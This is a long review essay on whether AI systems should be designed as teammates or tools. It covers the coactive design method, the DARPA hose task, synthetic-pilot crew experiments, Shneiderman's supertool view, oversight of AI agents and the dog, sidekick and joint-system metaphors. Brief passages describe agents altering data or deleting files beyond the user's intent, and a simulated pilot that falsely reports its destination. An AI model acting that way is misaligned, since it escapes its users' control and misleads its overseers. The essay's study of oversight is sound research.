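"Maintain common ground" is hard to turn into software. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method. It criticizes the usual practice of dividing a job into tasks and assigning each one to either the person or the machine. A plan made this way leaves out the coordination that the work still requires.

Their method begins by asking how each partner depends on the other. Interdependence is *hard* when one partner lacks something the job requires, as when a robot can't lift a heavy object without help. It is *soft* when a partner could manage alone but help would make the work faster or more reliable. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is managing soft interdependence. Johnson and colleagues suspect that managing soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones. Engineers can easily leave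 out support for it, because the machine passes its tests without it.

Each kind of help creates three types of requirements. *Observability* means that partners can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. *Predictability* means that each partner can rely on the other's actions when planning their own. *Directability* here works in both directions, covering a machine's warning to a person as well as a person's command to a machine.

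One mobile robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether an obstacle was passable. Its designer wanted a person to help with that judgement. The robot had to send a picture so the person could see the obstacle, and the person's answer had to change the robot's path. The robot also had to ask reliably whenever it was uncertain, because the person wouldn't otherwise know it needed help. The designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed the picture with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

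Johnson and colleagues applied the method to a larger problem, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot through tasks modelled on disaster work. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The designers broke the work into steps and rated how well the robot and the operator could each do every step, and whether either could help the other. The table simplifies their analysis of picking up the hose.

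| Step | Robot's ability | Operator's ability | What the designers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Could not recognise it | Could recognise it easily on video | A virtual hose that the operator dragged into position on the display, which gave the robot the real hose's location |
| Take the steps towards it | Could walk and balance | Could add little, because every signal took at least half a second | A walking program reliable enough to work without help |
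| Position the hand | Could do it, but not every time | Could do it, but not every time | A virtual arm that turned green if the robot could reach the chosen position and red if it couldn't |
| Check the grip | Could not tell whether it held the hose | Could judge from a good view | A three-dimensional scene that the operator could view from any angle |

The analysis also helped explain why the designers' first method for automating the grasp often failed. They recorded a successful grasp and replayed it, but the robot couldn't check its own grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. The designers then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement before it happened. Any error still meant abandoning the attempt and recording a new one, so in the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

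The team ran 50 of these recorded sequences during its five attempts at the hose task. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight by correcting the robot or trying another approach. The designers had also kept a slower way to control each arm joint separately. The operator used it for only 1 per cent of arm commands, but without it three of the five attempts would have failed.

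The team came first of 26, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points to the runner-up's 39. The robot still fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the high score to their system's ability to recover. However, they were describing their own team's victory, and the teams differed in many ways besides their design method. The competition also allowed retries, which suits a design that depends on recovering from mistakes, whereas a doctor who has given a clot-dissolving drug cannot undo the dose.

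The winning robot also took less initiative than the word "teammate" suggests. The operator found the hose, checked the grip and repeatedly paused or corrected the robot. Someone who preferred to call the robot a tool could accept nearly every feature in the table. The method adds a reason to look for these features before a failure shows that they are missing, especially in a machine that acts before anyone asks it to.

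### What counts as a team member

The National Academies committee requires a team member to have a role, the ability to work interdependently and some autonomy in carrying out its work. A soldier's gun, helmet and map don't count, however much the soldier relies on them, because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. The committee applies the same test to people, so several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders aren't a team.

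The committee doesn't think calling a machine a teammate makes it human or the equal of its partners, and it considers human-like features misleading when they encourage people to see an AI system as a person. It also holds that teammates can have different authority, as a navigator and a pilot do when only one of them makes the final decision. The committee notes broad agreement among researchers that people should be in charge of human-AI teams. It gives an ethical reason, that people are legally and morally accountable, and a practical one, that people work better when they are closely engaged.

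The committee defines team members by what they must do, know and contribute, in reply to critics who say that machines lack the mind a teammate needs. Working animals can coordinate with people by learning what human behaviour means in context, without understanding human beliefs. On this view, a machine that detects that a doctor has missed a reading and reports it in time has done a teammate's job, whether or not it understands anything.

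This reply is convincing for coordination, because observers can check it from behaviour. It is less convincing for the Basic Compact, which also requires partners to accept the shared goal and to invest effort in one another when they could just do their own narrow job. Even if a machine acts as if it had made that commitment in every situation its designers tested, its partners still won't know what it will do in a new one. The committee's own list of open research questions includes the limits of working with a machine that can interpret behaviour but not beliefs.

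Shneiderman makes a more practical objection, that designers may be unable to deliver what "teammate" implies, so users will be misled and disappointed. The National Academies concede that his argument has merit and that the AI systems of 2022 fell "substantially short" of the criteria for an effective teammate. They even cite a 2005 work by Klein, Feltovich and Woods, three of the five people who set out the ten challenges, as making similar points. They answer that the criteria give engineers a goal. They add that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, and that teammates can adapt to changing demands and back each other up in ways that separate individuals can't.

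The committee also thinks designers can draw on more than thirty years of research into human teams. But the same report says it is unclear whether models of human teamwork, or the methods for improving it, are appropriate for teams that include AI. If they aren't, designing machines as teammates loses much of its practical benefit. Finding out will take experiments that put a machine in a human team member's place.

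### A machine pilot in a human crew

McNeese, Demir and colleagues ran such an experiment with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft (*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, 2018). Three team members had to photograph targets on the ground and could communicate only by text. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about each target. The pilot flew the aircraft and agreed on its height and speed with the photographer, who reported whether the picture was good.

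The experiment used three kinds of three-member team, with ten teams of each kind. In the first, the pilot was a computer program and the other two members were people. In the second, all three were inexperienced people. In the third, an experimenter flew the aircraft for two inexperienced teammates and followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moments. The 70 participants came from Arizona State University, and most were students in their twenties. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in a single seven-hour session.

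The US Air Force's research laboratory had built the program to imitate how people think, using a well-known computer model of human memory and skill. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), a report to the US Navy, gives the detailed results.

| Average result | Program as pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
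|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The teams with the program scored about as well overall as the inexperienced human teams, and the difference between 293 and 249 could easily be chance. But they took longer to get a good photograph once they reached a target, and the program flew worse than the novices did. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates even though they had sent clear and timely messages. The researchers replaced those four scores with statistical estimates. This is a standard way to handle missing data, but here it removed from the comparison some of the program's worst failures, which a crew in the field would have had to deal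 with.

The program's main weakness was that it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know. It could ask for the information it needed to fly, but it didn't supply theirs in time, so they had to ask, sometimes more than once. According to the National Academies, this delayed work at the targets. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes how one member's way of communicating can gradually change everybody else's. In teams with the program, the people, like the program, came to rely more on requesting information than on volunteering it, and coordination suffered across the whole team.

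In the inexperienced all-human teams, questions about one another's status fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last. Cooke and colleagues read this as a sign that members had learned to coordinate without asking. In the teams with the program, the number stayed between 5 and 6. It had less room to fall because it started low, but those teams' overall scores also declined between the first mission and the last, which was the hardest.

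In earlier tests with simple computer programs as partners, the program averaged 889 points as a pilot over 120 runs, more than the inexperienced human pilots scored in the experiment. With human partners, it averaged 608. The two sets of tests weren't designed to be compared, but the drop of almost a third fits the main argument for designing machines as teammates, which is that testing a machine by itself reveals little about how it will perform with people.

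The human teammates also did most of the adapting, the reverse of what Klein, Woods and colleagues had asked for. The researchers gave them templates for writing to the pilot and advised them to state each target's name, type, speed limit, height limit and radius in full sentences, in one message. They were to avoid abbreviations and misspellings, since the program was unlikely to recognise "haere" as a target called "H-area".

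The teams with the experimenter as pilot performed best, and only they improved over the missions. Cooke and colleagues conclude that a machine that passed on information equally well could train a whole crew by example. The National Academies go further and describe the study as showing that a synthetic teammate could coach coordination, although the pilot in those teams was a person. They add that coaching of this kind improved teamwork in mock resuscitations. The experimenter also flew better than the novices, so the teams' advantage didn't come from communication alone. But the experimenter followed a script, which a program could also follow.

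In a later experiment, a trained experimenter imitated the program's limited way of communicating while 20 teams dealt with deliberate failures. Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that, over ten missions, the teams overcame more of the failures in which a display lost information, but fewer of those in which the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate a need. The teams also did badly in a simulated cyber-attack, when the pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and claimed to be going elsewhere. The experiment had no all-human teams for comparison, and they might have done no better. Still, a blank display is easy to notice, while people have less reason to check on a teammate that keeps sending plausible messages.

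These experiments predate today's language models, as does the review of research on human-autonomy teams by O'Neill and colleagues, which the National Academies cite in a 2020 version. The result that the program flew worse than a novice is therefore out of date. So are its difficulties with spelling and abbreviations, which a current language model handles easily. The failure to volunteer information could persist, because a model can write fluent answers and still provide information only when asked. The most direct test is to give a language model the pilot's job in the same task, let its teammates write as they please, and count how often the photographer has to ask for information the pilot already has.

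## The case for designing machines as tools

In the simulated aircraft, the photographer sometimes had to ask the program for information it already had. Supporters of machine teammates would improve the program so that it sent the information without being asked. A designer of tools could instead put the aircraft's height, speed and next target on the photographer's screen, where she could read them at any time.

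In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman gives a similar example. The designers of a rescue robot had it interpret its own video and send text descriptions to its operators, who would have learned more, and sooner, from the video itself. Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" leads designers into mistakes like this one by encouraging them to imitate people and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases, sensing things people can't and displaying a lot of information at once.

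### Groom and Nass on robot teammates

The Stanford researcher Clifford Nass showed that people treat computers socially. Even computer experts are polite to them, and people apply gender stereotypes to obviously synthetic voices. Many designers took these results as a reason to make machines more like people. Shneiderman calls this "Nass's fallacy", because the experiments didn't test whether a machine with no human-like features would have worked better.

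Nass himself came to doubt that robots could fill a human role. He and his student Victoria Groom made the case in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), and Groom, in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), set out its premises again. The argument runs as follows:

1. A human team succeeds when its members share a goal and an understanding of the task, put the team's needs before their own, see depending on one another as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. The others may never accept a member who falls short, or may reject that member when problems arise.
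2. People confirm these things about a partner through conversation, in which each side works out what the other means and checks that they agree.
3. Robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They have a few simple goals, which a person gave them, and little knowledge of what motivates people.
4. When designers present a robot as a teammate, people expect it to behave like a human one.
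5. The robot will therefore disappoint the people who work with it, and they will distrust and reject it.

Groom illustrates the gap with a search-and-rescue team. A human rescuer wants to survive, protect her colleagues and complete the task, so her colleagues can guess what she will do if the fire spreads. A robot may go into the fire and stay there until it is destroyed. Groom expects the robot's human partners to feel frustrated and even betrayed, because they have lost a team member they were counting on.

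Groom's statement that no robot had come close to holding a full conversation is out of date, since language models now converse fluently. Their fluency doesn't show whether they share a goal with anyone, and it may make disappointment more likely by leading people to expect a colleague's judgement from a machine that talks like one. The National Academies committee would also dispute the first premise, since working animals coordinate with people without meeting its requirement. Groom allowed that a robot might manage without mental models if another system did the same job and looked the same to its partners. The argument is therefore a prediction about how people will react to certain shortcomings, and it could turn out to be wrong if machines improve.

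People can respond socially even to machines designed for simple jobs, which creates a difficulty for those who favour tools. Groom cites a study of families who owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Half of them developed a social relationship with it, giving it a name, talking to it and arranging "play dates" with other Roombas. There are also anecdotes of soldiers who named their bomb-disposal robots and grieved when the robots were badly damaged. Groom concludes that designers have to plan for social reactions even when they intend to build a tool, and that giving a machine fewer and weaker signs of a social identity makes such reactions less likely.

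### Whose goals the machine pursues

Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, raise an objection to machine teammates that, unlike the previous argument, would still apply to more capable machines. They think collaboration assumes parties of similar status, who are capable of comparable kinds of intentional action and moral responsibility, or at least behave as if they were. A designed machine is instead in a relationship of *heteronomy*, the opposite of autonomy. It may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one person has always chosen those goals. That person's interests may differ from those of whoever is working with the machine.

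Suppose hospital managers want fewer scans, so they have the diagnostic program adjusted to warn of a torn aorta only when the signs are very strong. A doctor who thinks of the program as a colleague will take the lack of a warning as a clinical opinion, when it is partly the result of a decision to save money. If she thinks of the program as hospital equipment, she is more likely to ask who adjusted it and why. Robbins and colleagues argue that AI at work is mainly "an extension of capital, not of labor", since the employer will usually own and operate the supposed co-worker. Calling the arrangement collaboration makes it harder to see whose interests the machine serves.

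Human colleagues also follow their employers' instructions, but a doctor told to order fewer scans knows about the instruction and can object to it or warn the person beside her. The program will show its setting only if somebody designed it to do so.

The claim that people always choose the ends fits a program with a written objective better than one that learned its behaviour from examples, because the makers of a learned program may not be able to list everything it has learned to pursue. The argument also depends on a demanding idea of collaboration, in which collaborators must have equal status. The National Academies don't require equal status, so they could agree with Robbins and colleagues about how the program works and still count it as a team member.

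### High automation with high control

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale puts human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, so each step towards automation takes some control from the person. Shneiderman used to draw the same line in his own textbook, but *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces it with a square. Automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top, so a design can have a lot of both or very little of either.

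A land mine belongs in the lower left corner, because it is a simple device that nobody controls once it is laid. A pacemaker belongs in the lower right. It works automatically, and there is no time for a person to approve what it does. NASA's Mars rovers belong in the upper right. They detect obstacles and cliffs and plan ways around them, but dozens of people in a control centre direct their systems. The upper left is for activities such as cycling or playing the piano, in which people want to do the work themselves.

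Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both human control and automation, especially when a task is complex and poorly understood. They can hand over more to the machine as conditions become standard. Lifts, for example, once needed a human operator but now run automatically, while passengers choose the floor and firefighters can override the normal controls.

He compares four ways to give morphine or a similar drug to a patient in severe pain:

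| Automation | Human control | How the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals |
| High | Low | A machine chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels |
| Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours |
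| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a suitable dose, prevents overdoses and explains its limits, while hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre |

The high-automation, high-control pump is an attractive design, but it retains some of the old trade-off between automation and control. The patient decides when to ask for relief, and the machine decides how much to give. A patient with the simple trigger arguably has more say over the amount. People gain control over the system as a whole, because the patient receives explanations and the staff can intervene, but not over every decision within it. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy on different tasks. Without them, a manufacturer's claim that a product offers high levels of both is hard to check.

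Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which played a part in two fatal crashes. MCAS depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the software couldn't fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Excessive human control is dangerous because people make deadly mistakes, so a tool in Shneiderman's sense can block a command. Jet aircraft, for example, have an interlock that stops pilots from using reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

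### Supertools and tele-operated devices

Shneiderman uses the word *supertool* for a machine that greatly extends what a person can do. Microscopes and bulldozers are familiar examples. The Bloomberg Terminal is a digital one, and more than 300,000 users each pay $20,000 a year for it. It displays financial data in many windows side by side. The windows stay where the user puts them, so she can find a figure without searching. Clicking in one window brings up related information in the others, and neither feature requires information about what she intends to buy.

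Shneiderman uses the term *tele-bots* for tele-operated devices, which let a person act at a distance or in places that are hard to reach. A surgeon using the da Vinci surgical robot sits at a console and guides instruments inside the patient's body more precisely than would otherwise be possible. Many drones can hover, return to their starting point and follow a route by themselves, but Shneiderman still counts them as tele-bots because an operator chooses what they do. He notes that the US Air Force replaced the term "unmanned" with "remotely piloted" to make clear that somebody is responsible for the flight.

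In his lecture slides, Shneiderman puts pacemakers and dishwashers in a separate group he calls active appliances. People choose the settings, and the appliance then works without further guidance.

Shneiderman explicitly rejects the term "co-active partners", which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, but he would probably approve of much of their robot. They wanted partners who could observe, predict and direct one another, and he wants machines to be "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". The virtual arm that turned green or red is the kind of display he recommends. They disagree about how the machine should relate to the person. Johnson and colleagues also asked what information the machine needed about the person and when it should speak up, questions that a designer who thinks only of an operator and an instrument could easily overlook.

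Shneiderman also limits his objection to designers who take the teammate metaphor as their model. He has no problem with users who call their computers teammates, and he accepts that designers can borrow proven features from teammate designs.

### What the tool view asks of a designer

Shneiderman's design rules are meant to let people see and change what a machine is doing. The machine should continuously display the objects and actions that matter. It should acknowledge each command, show its progress and signal when it has finished. People should be able to act in quick, small, reversible steps. A good lift does much of this. The button lights up when pressed, a display shows which floor the lift has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives.

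In the emergency department, visible state would mean that the doctor could see which readings the diagnostic program had used, how old they were and which were missing. If the nurse had measured blood pressure in only one arm, the screen should show that the other reading was missing, because a difference between the arms can point to a torn aorta. Predictable response would mean that the same readings always produced the same warning, so the program could not gradually learn when to withhold one.

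Actions are harder to make reversible when the treatment is a clot-dissolving drug. The program could still draft the order and check the dose, both of which she can cancel, and let her start the drug. Reversibility matters more as software begins to act for people. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, says people should consider whether they could reverse what an AI does on their behalf, such as charging a credit card. He thinks it is a mistake to call AI a partner and prefers to treat it as a powerful tool whose input people must weigh carefully.

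The machine should also keep a detailed log, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. It should record what the program displayed and when, and what the doctor did next. The hospital could then study near misses as well as deaths. Shneiderman adds that some of the people who review these logs should be independent of the organisation that built or uses the machine.

Advocates of the tool view also ask designers not to give a machine a human voice, face or name unless the task needs one. Pilots may need spoken warnings because they are busy looking at other things, but the voice doesn't need a personality. Shneiderman objects to advice in IBM's design guide that a system should "endear itself to the user", and the US aviation regulator also warns against personifying AI. Some experimental evidence supports this caution. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, an older study, people took more responsibility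 for completing a task when they worked with a machine-like robot than with a humanoid one, especially when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. The researchers suggested machine-like robots for work in which the robot may be unreliable or personal responsibility is important. They thought humanoid robots might suit work that people have to delegate, if complacency isn't a major concern.

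How people think of a machine may also affect how they argue with it. In *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose that people who see a robot as an advanced tool will have technical disagreements with it, about how it carries out the task, and must trust its performance to reach a compromise. A doctor who saw a program this way would ask which reading had produced a warning, instead of wondering whether the program respected her judgement. The theory still needs testing.

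### Machines that act faster than people can follow

A surgeon directly controls a scalpel's movements, but no one has that kind of control over a machine that compares several courses of action and carries one out before anyone can follow its reasoning. Calling such a machine a tool could give people false confidence that somebody is in charge of each action.

The objection is older than today's AI. In *Direct Manipulation*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether users should control software directly or hand tasks to programs that learn their preferences and act for them. Maes thought direct control would have to give way to some delegation. Companies now sell AI agents that do what she described.

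Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, explain why these agents are difficult to supervise. An agent given a goal has room to decide how to pursue it, and may do so in a way the user didn't intend, such as by altering data or deleting files. It works quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone notices. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of agents in a workplace, found that an agent shared initiative and evaluative judgement with people and exerted some social control over them. The study concludes that the choice between tool and teammate is too simple.

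Shneiderman's reply begins with airbags and anti-lock brakes, which nobody would call teammates. Both act too quickly for a driver to intervene, so people have to exercise control before and after the event. They design the machine with extreme care, test it extensively, monitor it in use and improve it. On this view, a machine doesn't become a partner because it acts too fast for people to intervene.

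The reply is convincing for an airbag, which does one thing in well-understood circumstances. It is less convincing for defensive weapons, which Shneiderman places in the same corner of his square, because they must distinguish friends from enemies in widely varying conditions. In the same paper, he cites the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, as an example of excessive autonomy leading to disaster. He also says that complex tasks in varying conditions need a high level of human control, but an incoming missile may leave no time for it.

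Shneiderman (2026) also applies the tool view to AI agents. In his March newsletter, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, he argues that only people have goals and intentions, and that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He blames the word "agent" for many misconceptions about these systems. Under his approach, users could still begin with a request in ordinary language, then use a control panel to see other possibilities and refine the request with buttons, menus and sliders. He points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most of its users don't know about. A visible list would save them from guessing what to ask for, and removing the suggestion of a human-like agent would make it clearer that they are responsible for the result.

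Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, agreed with much of this. In December 2025, he and Lynda Tamine had argued that the metaphor of human-AI collaboration obscures questions of agency, accountability and labour. But he told Shneiderman that calling AI "just a tool" may understate the stakes. Shah thinks AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what people believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He liked the word "supertool", and suggested a competition to build a search interface that measurably helps people learn more than an empty chat box does. The control panel is still a proposal, and it addresses how people state a request more than how they supervise an agent already working on one.

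Other designers have focused on that later stage. Cohoon (2026), writing for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies long-standing rules for user interfaces to AI agents. People can set limits before an agent starts, stop it while it is working, and use version control to restore earlier code. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes a control room for people who direct several agents at once. The scarce resource there is the operator's ability to understand enough of what is happening to make good decisions. More displays won't help an operator who already has too many to read. Passi and Singh, who did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue that agents need more than a person in the loop. They distinguish three kinds of oversight: steering an agent, monitoring it as it works, and auditing its work afterwards.

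An audit can help a laboratory repair a damaged file, but it comes too late for a patient who has received the wrong drug. In an operating theatre, people who treat the machine as a tool therefore have to rely mainly on limits they set in advance. An anaesthetist could set a maximum dose for the infusion pump and let it make rapid adjustments below that level without following each one. Her limit would protect the patient only if she had foreseen what would be dangerous, a weakness it would share with the fixed alarms that Klein, Woods and colleagues criticised.

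## Positions that reject the choice between teammate and tool

Some researchers and practitioners think the choice between teammate and tool is the wrong one to start from, though Tong thinks it determines how people design and govern machines and which questions they research. Some of those who reject the choice look for a better comparison, such as a working dog or a loyal sidekick. Others would judge a person and a machine only by what they achieve together, or treat "tool" and "teammate" as two ends of a scale.

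### The working animal

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Greg Search (2026) describes supervising an uncrewed combat aircraft. Search, a test pilot, was the first in the US Air Force to operate one of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to serve as wingmen to fighter pilots. He writes that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". A software agent then flew the aircraft while he watched over it.

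A pilot who sees an ordinary autopilot do something unexpected can assume it has a fault. The agent runs on a trained model, and the Air Force wants it partly because it may find solutions its operator would not have thought of. An unexpected manoeuvre might therefore be a mistake or a good idea. A handler has a similar problem when a search dog pulls away from the path, because the dog may have found a missing person or smelled a rabbit.

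On its first flight in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold a set altitude and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. Search says a human or an autopilot would have found the turns easy to work out. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk that another unexpected turn would cause a mid-air collision. The team also had an expert on call, which combat crews won't have.

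Search thought this turn was wrong and overrode it, so it doesn't show that surprises can be valuable. He gives a hypothetical example of a surprise that could be right. If one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, a human pilot would change the route slightly, but an agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. Air Force manuals don't explain how an operator should judge whether that move is clever or a malfunction. Search expects operators under stress to reject anything they don't understand, which would waste the agent's main advantage.

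He proposes a manual for supervising agents that would apply to every aircraft using the same control software. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent. A pilot with twenty years of experience supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to fly strike missions in a B-2 bomber. But an agent only receives inputs and produces outputs, so one trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a strike mission more easily than to the same task in an area of another shape. The manual would therefore rate smaller tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release. Operators would also compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training.

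Search proposes that the manual express risk as a probability. Simulator runs would measure how reliable the agent is at each task. Operators would still have to consider whether their sensors were giving the agent data as good as its training data. A bug in the latest software update could also cause errors, however much the agent had practised.

The manual would also account for the operator's attention. Search says he can land only one drone at a time with a joystick but could perhaps manage hundreds that patrol fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send her drone a command only once every five minutes. The manual would then rate the drone's task as more difficult, because the agent would have to manage for longer without her.

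An operator may need to know how reliable an agent is when it surprises her, rather than how reliable it is on each task. Suppose an agent makes 100 turns and 95 are good. The operator finds ten of them surprising, including all five bad ones. The agent is 95 per cent reliable, but only half of its surprising turns are good. She needs the second figure to decide whether to override a surprising turn, and simulator runs can provide it only if people watch and record which turns surprise them. She also needs to know how much harm each mistake could do. In a test flight, overriding a good turn does little harm, but allowing a bad one could cause a collision. In combat, overriding a good turn could also be fatal if the drone was drawing an enemy away from her.

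Robotics researchers had already taken the comparison with dogs further than Search does. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews their work, including a 2016 paper by Phillips and colleagues. People have long worked with animals to hunt, to detect bombs, drugs and disease, and to find missing people. A dog contributes a sense of smell that its handler lacks, and neither could do the job as well alone. Phillips and colleagues conclude that a machine doesn't need to imitate people to work with them, and that full imitation would neglect the skills only a robot can bring.

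Shneiderman makes the same complaint about imitation, but he uses it as an argument against machine teammates. McCarthy's review suggests that the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it because people who prefer tools often treat "a teammate of humans" as if it meant "a human teammate". A dog can be the first without being the second. Nancy Cooke, who helped run the experiments with the simulated aircraft, similarly suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. She did so in an online discussion that McCarthy started among human factors researchers (McCarthy, 2023, *Tools or Teammates?*).

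The comparison with dogs doesn't fully avoid the choice between teammate and tool, though. Most of the researchers who use it consider the dog a teammate, and another participant in the discussion, Heather Lum, was still trying to work out when an animal stops being a tool and becomes a teammate. Dogs are also a poor guide to how machines change. A handler can get to know one dog over several years, and its habits change slowly, but a software update can change every aircraft in a fleet overnight. The operators' experience with the old software may then mislead them.

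### The sidekick

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), who design and build prototypes for the US military, found the debate "quite sterile" when they had to decide what to build. In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, they suggest that designers think of a fictional sidekick, such as Batman's butler Alfred. A sidekick does some of the hero's work and makes the rest easier. He anticipates what the hero needs and provides it how the hero prefers, without getting in the way. Unlike "teammate", "sidekick" also makes it clear who is in charge.

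The team looked back over more than a dozen projects and voted on the design principles they had in common. They settled on six:

- Automate chores that don't need the user's brain.
- Fit the help to the way the user already works, and let the user turn it off.
- Make the machine reliable and open about what it is doing, and keep it to tasks it can do well.
- Collect feedback, both from what users say and from what they do.
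- Choose a simple design over a clever one.
- Show each user the information that suits their skills and current task.

They applied these principles to ALFRED, a program for army intelligence analysts who have far more documents than they can read. It searches hundreds of thousands of documents in the background and summarises those relevant to the analyst's report. Its suggestions depend on how far she has got with the report and what she is likely to need later. Whenever she approves a source or saves a document, the program uses her choice to improve its next suggestions. Its screen shows only four types of data, because the designers thought more would slow her down.

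A program that learns from the analyst's choices could also reinforce her mistakes. If she has settled on the wrong explanation, she will probably save documents that support it, and the program may then find her more documents like them. A program that had learned what the crew of the *Vincennes* expected to see could have made their misreading worse. Bruni and colleagues recognise that a sidekick can introduce errors and complacency, but none of their principles covers when it should contradict the hero.

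The metaphor fits CHEWBACCA, another of their prototypes, less well. CHEWBACCA guides junior US Navy aircraft mechanics through difficult repairs with instructions shown in augmented-reality glasses. It combines the official diagrams with tips from other mechanics so that a beginner can work like an expert. Here the sidekick supplies the expertise and the hero follows its instructions. Calling the mechanic the hero doesn't help them when they suspect an instruction is wrong.

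Bruni and colleagues describe how they designed these prototypes, but they don't report whether analysts or mechanics worked better with them. They consider only pairs of one person and one machine, whereas an emergency crew has several people whose preferences may conflict. They planned to compare the sidekick with other design frameworks later. They also have a commercial reason to promote the word "sidekick", because Aptima, which employs two of them, owns it as a trademark.

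### Joint cognitive systems

In the 1980s, David Woods, one of the researchers behind the ten challenges, and Erik Hollnagel took a different approach. Woods defined a *cognitive system* as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan, monitor and change what it does. People and some machines fit this definition. A person and such a machine working together form a *joint cognitive system*, and designers should judge the performance of the whole.

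Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic programs. One is right in 90 of 100 cases and shows only its answer. The other is right in 85 but also shows which readings are missing. Doctors who use the first program accept most of its errors and reject a few of its correct answers, so they are right in 88 cases. Doctors who use the second can see when to doubt it and are right in 91. A hospital that tested the programs without doctors would buy the first, although its patients would do better with the second.

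Michael Rayo, who designs such systems at Ohio State University, rejected both labels in the forum discussion. He thinks "teammate" can make people forget that machines aren't human, and he considers "tool" dangerous because it hides how a machine affects its users' thinking. A machine that draws a conclusion from data can change what people notice and how they see the problem. For example, after the emergency doctor reads "heart attack" on the screen, she may ask the patient different questions.

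Rayo starts with the work to be done, such as detecting events, making sense of them and responding, and asks how people and machines can do it together. According to McCarthy, Rayo and his colleagues have developed tests that compare combinations of people and machines on overall performance, brittleness, and how far they can adapt to demands their designers did not plan for. McCarthy also describes a 2019 chemistry study by Duros and colleagues as a rare case in which complementarity was measured. Chemists predicted correctly about 66 per cent of the time and a machine about 72 per cent, but accuracy rose to about 76 per cent when the chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered. The gain is encouraging but small, and it comes from laboratory work in which nobody had to act within seconds.

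The main weakness of this approach is that it helps designers judge a system more than it helps them invent one. If doctors do badly with a program, their joint score doesn't show whether to change the software, the screen or the training. Designers also need something to test and enough realistic cases to test it on, but the most dangerous cases are often rare.

People therefore tend to return to comparisons when they start designing. Rayo's own minimum requirements for a machine come from research on making automation a "team player", including the Basic Compact and common ground. McCarthy accepts joint performance as the right measure but finds the teammate metaphor "particularly compelling" as a guide to design. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2023) uses joint cognitive systems as a framework for building AI teammates, on condition that people stay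 in control. The joint cognitive systems approach is compatible with either label, but it requires anyone who prefers one to show that people do better work with the resulting machine.

### A matter of degree

*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, a set of essays on whether people should view an AI system as a tool or a teammate, was published online by the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in June 2025 and appeared in its June 2026 issue. The title's wording implies that a designer can make a machine more like either one, so a machine could be partly each.

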